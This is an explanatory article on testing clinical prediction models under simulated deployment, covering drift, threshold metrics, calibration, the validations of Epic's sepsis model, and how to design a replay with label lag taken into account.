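# Testing clinical prediction models under simulated deployment: drift over time and operational value

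## What clinical prediction models do and how they are usually scored

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a stated outcome, such as sepsis, readmission or death. Some are logistic regressions with a handful of inputs, others are deep neural networks that run inside a hospital's electronic health record, and hospitals use both to decide which patients get attention first. Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts outcomes in past records held back from training. Deployment simulation is a further test that imitates live use without affecting anyone's care. It addresses drift and operational value, which a good result on held-back records does not settle. Drift is a change over time in a deployed model's performance or in the data that determine it. Operational value is the change in outcomes, workload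 and cost from using the model in a particular workflow, compared with not using it.

### From a patient's data to an outcome

Predicting deterioration on a general hospital ward is a typical use of clinical prediction models. Vital signs often worsen around 24 hours before a patient dies or moves to intensive care, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), and staff sometimes fail to notice. Hospitals therefore use early warning scores such as NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians recommends and hospitals across NHS England use for adults. NEWS2 gives points for abnormal vital signs and takes no account of age, frailty or laboratory results. It produces a points total rather than a probability, but staff act on it much as they would on a probability.

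A nurse first measures the patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate and enters them in the record. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) cites delays and gaps at this step as one reason early warning scores do poorly at detecting imminent events. Software then computes a score from the latest values and compares it with the flagging threshold, the risk score or rank above which a patient is due for action.

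Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed deployed models and found five ways that a flag reaches staff: a pop-up that the user must acknowledge, a passive display on a chart or dashboard, a worklist of high-risk patients, a link to a prepared set of orders, and a message to a particular team. On the ward in this example, the flag pages a rapid response nurse. Any benefit to the patient comes from the nurse's visit to the bedside, where the nurse examines the patient and may start treatment or arrange a transfer to intensive care.

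An alert may not lead to a visit. Bedoya and colleagues (2019), as described by Amusa and colleagues, followed 85,322 patients at two Duke University hospitals before and after the hospitals added automatic advisories to NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. The system issued 175,357 advisories in 12 months, more than 100 in a single day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The adjusted hazard ratio for intensive care transfer or death (the rate after launch relative to the rate before) was 0.94 at the academic hospital (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 at the community hospital (0.77 to 1.05). The study did not demonstrate a benefit, though the intervals are compatible with a modest one.

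Other ward systems have had different results. Amusa and colleagues also list a cluster-randomised trial of the CONCERN model, which reported 35.6% lower mortality, and a trial with a staggered rollout in which a digital early warning score changed neither mortality nor intensive care admissions. They attribute much of the variation in the field to how hospitals fit a model into the working day, which the usual performance measures do not cover.

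### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 50 deteriorate. The score flags 80% of those 50 and correctly leaves 90% of the other 950 unflagged.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

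Three measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ all who deteriorate = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ all who do not deteriorate = 855 ÷ 950 = 90%
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = true positives ÷ all flagged = 40 ÷ 135 = 30%

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients who deteriorated and patients who did not, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the flag appears. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate, so it is more relevant to the nurse responding to a flag. In this example, seven in ten visits are to a patient who was not going to deteriorate, even though sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%.

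The low PPV comes from the rarity of the outcome. With *prevalence* standing for the share of patients who have the outcome,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

On a quieter ward where only 2% of patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 14%. PPV rises when the condition is more common. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives. Its specificity was only 64%, far worse than the ward score's, but its PPV was 72% because nearly half the women had cancer. A score with ADNEX's sensitivity of 95% and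 specificity of 64% would have a PPV of about 12% on the ward of 1,000 patients.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed patients. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (2026), a systematic review, includes a deterioration model with a sensitivity of 47.4% and a specificity of 97.2%. In the cohort of 1,000, it would flag about 50 patients, nearly half of them correctly, and miss 26 of the 50 who deteriorate. Whether that is better than 135 flags and ten missed patients depends on how many patients the nurse can see and on the consequences of a missed case.

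Overall accuracy, the share of patients a score classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is rare. The ward score classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a score that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

### Ranking and calibration

Every figure so far applies to one threshold, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at each possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than a patient without it. The cohort contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the patient with the outcome scores higher in 40,375 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical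 deterioration* reports that early warning scores in common use for adults have AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78 and often detect fewer than a quarter of events, though results vary widely between hospitals.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures only discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

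Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of all the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should deteriorate. Two numbers often summarise it, and both use log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]. To get them, analysts fit two small regressions of the outcome on the model's own predictions:

- logit(observed risk) = *a* + logit(predicted risk), where *a* is the calibration intercept, ideally 0
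- logit(observed risk) = *a′* + *b* × logit(predicted risk), where *b* is the calibration slope, ideally 1

The intercept shows whether predicted risks are too low or too high on average. In the 894 women, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91 but an intercept of 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds raises a predicted risk of 10% to about 20%, a large error for a model with a decision threshold at 10%.

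The slope shows whether the predictions are too spread out or too bunched together. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. Suppose instead that a model has a slope of 0.7, with *a′* at 0, and gives a patient a risk of 80%. Those are odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.97, which converts back to odds of about 2.6 to 1 and a risk of 73%. The model is overconfident at the low end too, where the same arithmetic turns a predicted 5% into 11%. A prediction of 50% needs no correction in this example, but a different *a′* would move that point. A slope well below 1 on new patients is a common sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones.

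Two numbers can miss errors in the middle of the range of predicted risk, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which shows observed against predicted risk across the whole range. They also say that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model. Neither measure accounts for the harm of a missed case or an unnecessary action, whereas net benefit does, by subtracting false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives.

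### What validation on past records leaves untested

The same measures can give very different results on different patients. Internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the training data. A team with ward records from 2021 to 2023 might train on a random 80% of admissions and test on the rest, or use cross-validation or bootstrapping, which repeat the training and testing on many different samples. This detects overfitting, but it cannot show how the model performs when clinical practice or patients change, because the test admissions come from the same months and wards as the training admissions.

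In temporal validation, the team trains the model on data from 2021 to 2023 and tests it on data from 2024. Van Calster and colleagues class this as a form of external validation because the patients come from a different period, but it differs from a test at another hospital. This test gives direct evidence about one later year at one site. Performance in 2025 and 2026 remains uncertain, and a single average for 2024 can hide a decline that began in the autumn.

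External validation in the narrower sense takes the model to a different hospital or setting. Amusa and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that only about 10% of clinical prediction models ever go through it. Epic, a large American maker of health record software, supplied many hospitals with a sepsis model that had done well in internal validation. When Wong and colleagues tested it externally in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of hospitalised patients, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026). *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) mentions prediction models for antipsychotic treatment in schizophrenia that performed well where researchers had trained them but fell almost to chance elsewhere. A good external result also calls for caution, because it holds for one place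 and one period, and the next hospital may differ.

Even a model that passes all these tests has usually been tested on a research extract, a tidy copy of the record assembled after the event. In the extract, a blood result timed at 02:00 appears in the 02:00 row. On the ward, the laboratory may not have released that result until 03:15, so a score due at 02:30 would have been calculated without it. Validation on past records also doesn't test whether a nurse would be free to respond to a prediction, or whether responding early would help the patient recover.

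Fosset and colleagues argue that this gap persists after launch. A model can keep its discrimination and calibration while its benefit disappears, for instance because clinicians have changed their routines and alerts no longer lead to action. The benefit can also last while performance slips, if clinicians override the predictions that have become unhelpful. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a scoping review, concludes that before adopting a model, hospitals should look beyond performance figures for evidence from a setting like their own, a clear clinical action tied to the output, and a workflow that can handle the extra work.

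### Three ways to simulate deployment

A replay runs the model through past records in date order, using at each date only what was then known. For the night in question, the model would get only the values that had reached the record by 02:30. Over several years of records, a replay shows how many flags each shift would have received, how many hours of warning each flag would have given, and whether PPV or calibration changed from month to month, so it is a natural way to study drift before launch. However, it requires timestamps for when each measurement became visible to software, and many archives store only when a nurse took it. The archived outcomes also reflect the care patients actually received, without anyone acting on the replayed flags, so a patient whom an attentive nurse rescued without the model's help may count as a false alarm.

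A workflow simulation also accounts for staff. It is a computer model of patients, staff, schedules and actions that estimates what follows from a prediction model's scores. If the 1,000 patients pass through the ward in ten days, the 135 flags come to 13 or 14 a day. A nurse with time for eight visits a day will reach some of the 40 true positives late or not at all. The simulation can estimate how many, then test the effect of adding a second nurse or raising the threshold. Of the three methods, only this one can quantify operational value before anyone changes how the ward works. The estimate is no better than its assumptions, especially about the share of flags that staff act on and the amount of harm that an early visit prevents. At Duke, where nurses ignored 86% of advisories, a simulation that assumed a response to every advisory would have overstated the number of responses about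 sevenfold.

In a silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the hospital runs the model on live data but hides its output from clinicians. This reveals faults that tests on archived data miss, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late or a field that the live system leaves empty. The hospital can also measure sensitivity and PPV on current patients once their outcomes are known. But a silent run usually lasts weeks or months, which is too short to show much about drift over years. Because clinicians don't see the flags, it also can't show how staff would respond to them or whether patients would benefit.

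The methods work best together. A replay can supply the flags for a workflow simulation, and a silent run can show whether the timing and volume of flags in the replay were accurate. Measuring the actual effect on patients still requires live use with a comparison group.

### How widely US hospitals use and test prediction models

In 2025, 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which national surveys define as machine-learning and other predictive models, including some that forecast missed appointments or help with billing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report this estimate in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025). About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, the category that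 includes ward deterioration scores. Adoption was about 24 percentage points higher in hospitals that belong to a larger system than in independent ones, after adjustment for other characteristics. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the developer of their health record system.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) put adoption at 71% for 2024. The two figures do not show a decline, because they count different things. The 71% figure covers only models that display their output through the health record, and it leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know". The later figure includes models outside the record and counts "don't know" as no.

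The 2024 survey is still the newest source on local testing, because Richwine and colleagues do not report the 2025 answers. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Chang and colleagues found that 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some models on their own data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. Fewer hospitals had done these checks on all or most of their models. For accuracy, the share was 71% overall, 76% in hospitals that belong to a system, and 41% in independent ones. A further 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy.

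These are hospitals' own reports, from a survey with a 51% response rate, and a hospital needed to do little testing to answer yes. The questionnaire gave "sensitivity or specificity" as its example of accuracy, so a yes could mean anything from computing both once on an old extract to replaying five years of records and then running the model silently for six months.

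## Fixing the decision, the moment of prediction and the outcome

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested one sepsis model on one hospital's records and got AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47, depending on how late in each patient's stay they stopped counting its scores. All three figures are valid, but which one matters depends on what staff will do with a flag and when they will see it. A team needs to settle both before it runs any test, because otherwise it could pick whichever version gives the best result.

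### What to write down

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone testing a clinical model first specify the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, the horizon (how far ahead the prediction reaches) and how often the score updates. A test of operational value must also name the person who acts, the action and the comparison. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment reduces deaths. For an invented sepsis alert on medical wards, the list could read as follows.

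| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The rapid response nurse on duty |
| Action | A bedside review within 30 minutes, then tests and antibiotics if infection looks likely |
| When staff see the score | The first time it crosses the threshold, with later alerts muted |
| Eligible patients | Adults on medical wards with no order yet for antibiotics, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test common in suspected sepsis) |
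| Outcome and horizon | Sepsis, by a named definition, within 12 hours |
| Comparison | The same wards and staff without the alert |

AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* describes a hospital that made different choices. It used a sepsis warning from Epic, the health record company, to notify pharmacists about emergency patients. Over five months, the hospital assigned about 600 patients to either standard care or standard care plus the warning. The notifications shortened the time to antibiotics. A flag raised after a doctor has ordered tests can still be useful for this purpose, because a pharmacist can cut the wait for the drug, but it would be useless to a nurse looking for patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

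### Which patients, and which sepsis

Eligibility criteria alone can change the AUROC substantially. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model in a silent run at Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but 68% of these were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so most were easy to rank below the sick ones. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version was also sensitive to patient mix, with worse performance at hospitals with more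 sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Excluding patients can also raise a model's measured sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of septic encounters at the University of Michigan. The study set the threshold there to give a sensitivity of 60%, but if the excluded patients were counted as missed, sensitivity would be about 42%.

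The outcome needs the same care, because hospitals and researchers use several definitions of sepsis. Each has its own "time zero", the moment at which sepsis officially begins and the model's chance to predict it ends. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters | Median time from arrival to time zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
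| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

Epic designed the model around Sepsis-3, and Mass General Brigham trained it locally on that definition, but its AUROC was highest on SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 places time zero latest, so more test results and vital signs are available to the model. Across the definitions in the table, AUROC rises as time zero gets later. The definitions also select different patients, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

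A further drawback of Sepsis-3, as these studies compute it, is that a patient counts as septic only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a model flags a septic patient whom nobody treats, the flag counts as a false positive. Because of this limit, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their study cannot show whether the model finds the cases that clinicians miss altogether.

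### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that produced a score from 0 to 100. Its 50 inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In the 2021 external validation mentioned earlier, researchers at Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and flagged 18% of hospitalisations. Its PPV was 12%, or about eight flagged hospitalisations for each one with sepsis. Many of the patients it correctly flagged were already on antibiotics.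 Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely treatment, or one in every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up hypothetical and said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It argued that the chosen threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It also said that in live use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

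Epic was right that a threshold makes sense only for a particular user, but a higher one would have found even fewer than 33% of septic patients, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The disagreement over how to define the outcome better explains the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's own figures. NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, noted that Epic had defined sepsis by treatment and care, while the Michigan team used criteria from public health and Medicare authorities. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

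### Predictions that borrow clinicians' suspicion

Suppose a sepsis model uses clinicians' orders among its inputs. At 14:20 a doctor who is worried about a patient orders blood cultures and a lactate test. These orders raise the patient's score from 4 to 7 at 14:30, above the alert threshold of 6. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 15:10. A study of past records would count this as a true positive with 40 minutes' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis ten minutes before the alert.

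Yang and colleagues distinguish this from data leakage, in which a test uses information that was not available at the time of the prediction. The orders at 14:20 were in the record at 14:30, so checking timestamps would not reveal a problem. But the orders would not exist for a patient whom nobody had begun to suspect of having the condition.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect for the first version of Epic's model. They took 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and used the highest score in each one up to a cut-off. Moving the cut-off earlier produced the AUROCs at the start of this section:

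| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The study counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment. In 85% of septic hospitalisations, at least one came before the patient met the formal criteria, so for most patients the usual evaluation included scores from after clinicians had started to respond. Blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before fluids. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected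 some of the inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

Clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, reflected in their orders, explains only part of the fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the decline came from the harder task of predicting earlier. The split is rough, because a worried nurse may take vital signs more often, so the simple model's inputs can still reflect suspicion.

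In response to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had seen 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner in live use. The mortality figure is weak evidence because it comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have brought milder cases into the later group. The faster antibiotics are easier to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.47, since an alert that arrives after the first order can still speed up later treatment.

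### The revised model before clinicians respond

Epic released the second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. The second version also uses medication administration and procedures as inputs, so its predictions may still reflect what clinicians already suspected.

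Wong and colleagues tested the later version of the sepsis model on live data from 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, 3.3% of them with sepsis. Using each patient's scores up to the moment they met the Sepsis-3 criteria, they found encounter-level AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. They then repeated the analysis using only scores up to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came before the criteria were met. This order is a proxy for clinical recognition, because no record shows when a clinician first became concerned. The later version's AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the largest fall at any site was 0.03.

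This is encouraging for the second version. Among the septic patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. The decline of 0.02 or 0.03 may overstate the model's dependence on orders, because predicting earlier is harder and some decline would be normal even for a model that didn't depend on them.

It could also understate it. A doctor may be concerned for an hour before ordering anything, and closer observation during that hour can already raise the score. The alerts were also live, so some orders that marked "recognition" may have been responses to the model. Wong and colleagues think a large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change and all four systems had previously used alerts from the first version.

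The results from Mass General Brigham, where clinicians saw no alerts, are harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues found no decline for Sepsis-3 when they cut off scores at the first culture or antibiotic order, but their Sepsis-3 clock already stops at that point, so the cut-off could hardly have changed the result. When they stopped at the first lactate order instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that performance before recognition did not degrade significantly, which is difficult to reconcile with that drop. The mix of patients may also have changed, because a summary of PPV across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with several plausible proxies, which matters here because the result changed with the choice of proxy.

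### Scoring every hour, every alert or every admission

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores during a long stay, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as one prediction. For example, suppose a model scores four patients hourly from 01:00 to 06:00. Patients A and B deteriorate at 06:30, while C and D stay well. The model flags A at 01:00, 05:00 and 06:00, and C at 02:00, 03:00, 04:00 and 05:00. It never flags B or D.

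| What counts as one prediction | Flags | Correct flags | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hourly score, for deterioration within 3 hours | 7 | 2 | 29% | 2 of 6 hours (33%) |
| Each alert, muted for 8 hours afterwards, for deterioration within 3 hours | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 2 patients |
| Each admission, for deterioration at any later time | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 of 2 patients |

The scores are the same in every row. Muting does the most damage here because A's false alarm at 01:00 silences the useful alerts at 05:00 and 06:00.

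Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same pattern in 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. When they evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model per patient, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they evaluated it every hour, looking eight hours ahead, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

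They argue that the per-patient figure is too optimistic because it relies on hindsight. For a septic patient they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Ward staff can't know in advance which eight hours those will be, and any false alarm earlier in a septic patient's stay isn't counted.

Tuttle and colleagues' hourly AUROC is unusually low, however. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Both studies used versions trained on local data, while Tufts ran the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. That probably makes the task harder, because most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and giving higher scores early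 in the stay doesn't raise an AUROC calculated within a single hour.

The horizon changes the apparent workload just as much. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would need to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one at any later point in the stay. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at two county emergency departments, 41% of septic encounters had an alert from the first version at some point, but sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%. A nurse who must respond to each alert needs the short-horizon figures, while the longer horizon is reasonable for a team that puts patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay.

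### Why true positives are not prevented outcomes

Even with the right unit, a true positive only means that an outcome followed a flag. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, set out what it would take to get from there to outcomes prevented. For a model that makes one prediction per patient, and past records in which nobody acted on it,

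expected outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives,

where ρ is the risk with the action divided by the risk without it. The ward score in the previous section had 40 true positives. If a nurse's visit lowers each patient's risk by a quarter, ρ is 0.75 and the score prevents ten deteriorations. It could prevent all 40 only if the visit always worked.

The formula assumes that the action helps every patient in the same proportion. Suppose two models each identify 100 of the 200 patients who will deteriorate, but one identifies patients who respond to treatment and the other identifies patients whom it is too late to help. The models have the same sensitivity, but acting on their predictions benefits patients only with the first model.

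Repeated predictions add a further problem because past records show what happened without alerts. In live use, the first alert may lead to treatment that changes the patient's blood pressure and therefore every later score. The records are therefore no guide to live use after the first alert. Counting every time point, which Schuler and colleagues call aggregated-time evaluation, does not account for this. A fixed-time evaluation, say at four hours after admission, avoids the problem but tests a system that runs only at that hour.

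They recommend counting only each patient's first alert and treating any later outcome as correctly predicted. The archive and live use should match up to that alert. The number of first alerts is then a fair estimate of workload, provided that staff mute later alerts, and the number of true positives estimates the maximum number of outcomes the system could prevent. The method also avoids the dependence on hindsight that Tuttle and colleagues criticise, because the time of the first alert depends only on scores up to that point. Its weakness is that it credits alerts too generously, since an alert on Monday counts as correct for an outcome on Friday.

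Schuler and colleagues checked the argument in a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each arm. Each patient was a point moving along a line. The outcome was drifting too far to the right, and the treatment was a push to the left, which failed if the point was already moving too fast.

| Alert threshold | True positives, every time point | True positives, first alert | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
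|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 289 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 324 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13 | 27 |

In the trial, a threshold of 0.2 prevented eight times as many outcomes as 0.4, because its alerts came early enough for the intervention to work. The count at every time point wrongly favours 0.4. The first-alert count ranks the two thresholds correctly and stays above the true benefit at every threshold except 0.8, where the numbers are small and chance can reverse their order. It is still a poor forecast of the size of the benefit. At 0.4 it allows for up to 348 prevented outcomes, but the trial prevented only 74.

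The choice of method also matters for staffing. Schuler and colleagues applied the same counts to hospital records scored by the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate within 12 hours. At a threshold of 4%, it produced 406,987 hourly alerts, and 7% of them were correct. Only 61,753 of these were first alerts, and 14% of those patients later deteriorated. A hospital that planned nurse staffing from the hourly count would expect more than six times as many alerts as one that silenced further alerts for each patient after the first.

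## Replaying past records as if the model were live

Once a team has chosen the decision, the outcome and how it will count flags, it can start the replay. The replay can include training as well as scoring. In that case, the team picks a past date, builds the model it could have built then and tests it on the patients who came next.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients at discharge who are likely to die or return within 90 days, and it has records from 2018 to 2025.

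1. Choose a start date that leaves enough earlier patients to train a model and enough later ones to test it, such as 1 July 2021.
2. Select the training patients, keeping only those whose outcomes the hospital could have known on that date.
3. Train the model and set the flagging threshold, using only these patients for every choice.
4. Freeze the model and the threshold.
5. Score the next period, July to September 2021, giving the model only the data that had reached the record when each score was due.
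6. Record the number of flags per day and, from the outcomes, the AUROC, calibration, sensitivity and PPV.
7. Move the date forward three months and repeat until the records run out.

At step 7 the hospital can keep the original model, which shows how long it lasts without retraining, or go back to step 2 and retrain. Retraining can use an expanding window, which keeps every earlier patient and so provides more data, or a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent few years and so drops patients treated under old routines. The hospital can compare all these options by replaying them on the same records.

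*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks perform on changing data, arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Each row tracks one model's performance over time, and each column compares models of different ages on the same patients. Comparing models within a column helps to explain a bad quarter. If a newly trained model does as badly as an old one, the patients were probably harder to rank and retraining would not have helped.

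*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) compares models trained on different years of data from public hospitals in Hong Kong. The researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2013 model had the highest AUROC for predicting death, at 0.881. The newest model, from 2017, scored 0.878, and the oldest, from 2008, scored 0.852, less than 0.03 below the best.

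### Label lag and the training calendar

Label lag is the delay between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known. With a 90-day outcome, a model trained on 1 July can learn only from predictions made by 2 April. For a hospital that retrains every quarter, the calendar looks like this:

| Training date | Latest usable prediction | Period scored | All outcomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
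| 1 July 2021 | 2 April 2021 | July to September 2021 | 29 December 2021 |
| 1 October 2021 | 3 July 2021 | October to December 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
| 1 January 2022 | 3 October 2021 | January to March 2022 | 29 June 2022 |

Even with quarterly retraining, the newest training record is three months old when the model goes into use and six months old when the model is replaced. The last column matters if the replay includes a rule such as "retrain when AUROC falls below 0.75". A fall in AUROC during the summer could not trigger retraining on 1 October, because the hospital would not have the full results until late December. Any delay in recording outcomes pushes all these dates back further.

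Deaths need particular care because they can be recorded before survival can be confirmed. On 1 July the hospital already knows that a patient discharged on 1 June died on 10 June, but it cannot know which of the other patients discharged that day will still be alive on 30 August. Adding only the known deaths would make the training patients look too sick, while counting everyone else as a survivor would make them look too healthy. Unless the model can handle incomplete follow-up, it is simplest to leave out everyone discharged after 2 April.

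*Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model* (Morse, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted which children would develop chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. The model scored 1,270 admissions between April and September 2019, but the team had to wait until October 2020 to measure its performance. The AUROC had fallen from 0.76 on the development data to 0.63. The 0.63 is imprecise because 70% of the patients had too few follow-up tests to establish an outcome and only 20 had confirmed disease.

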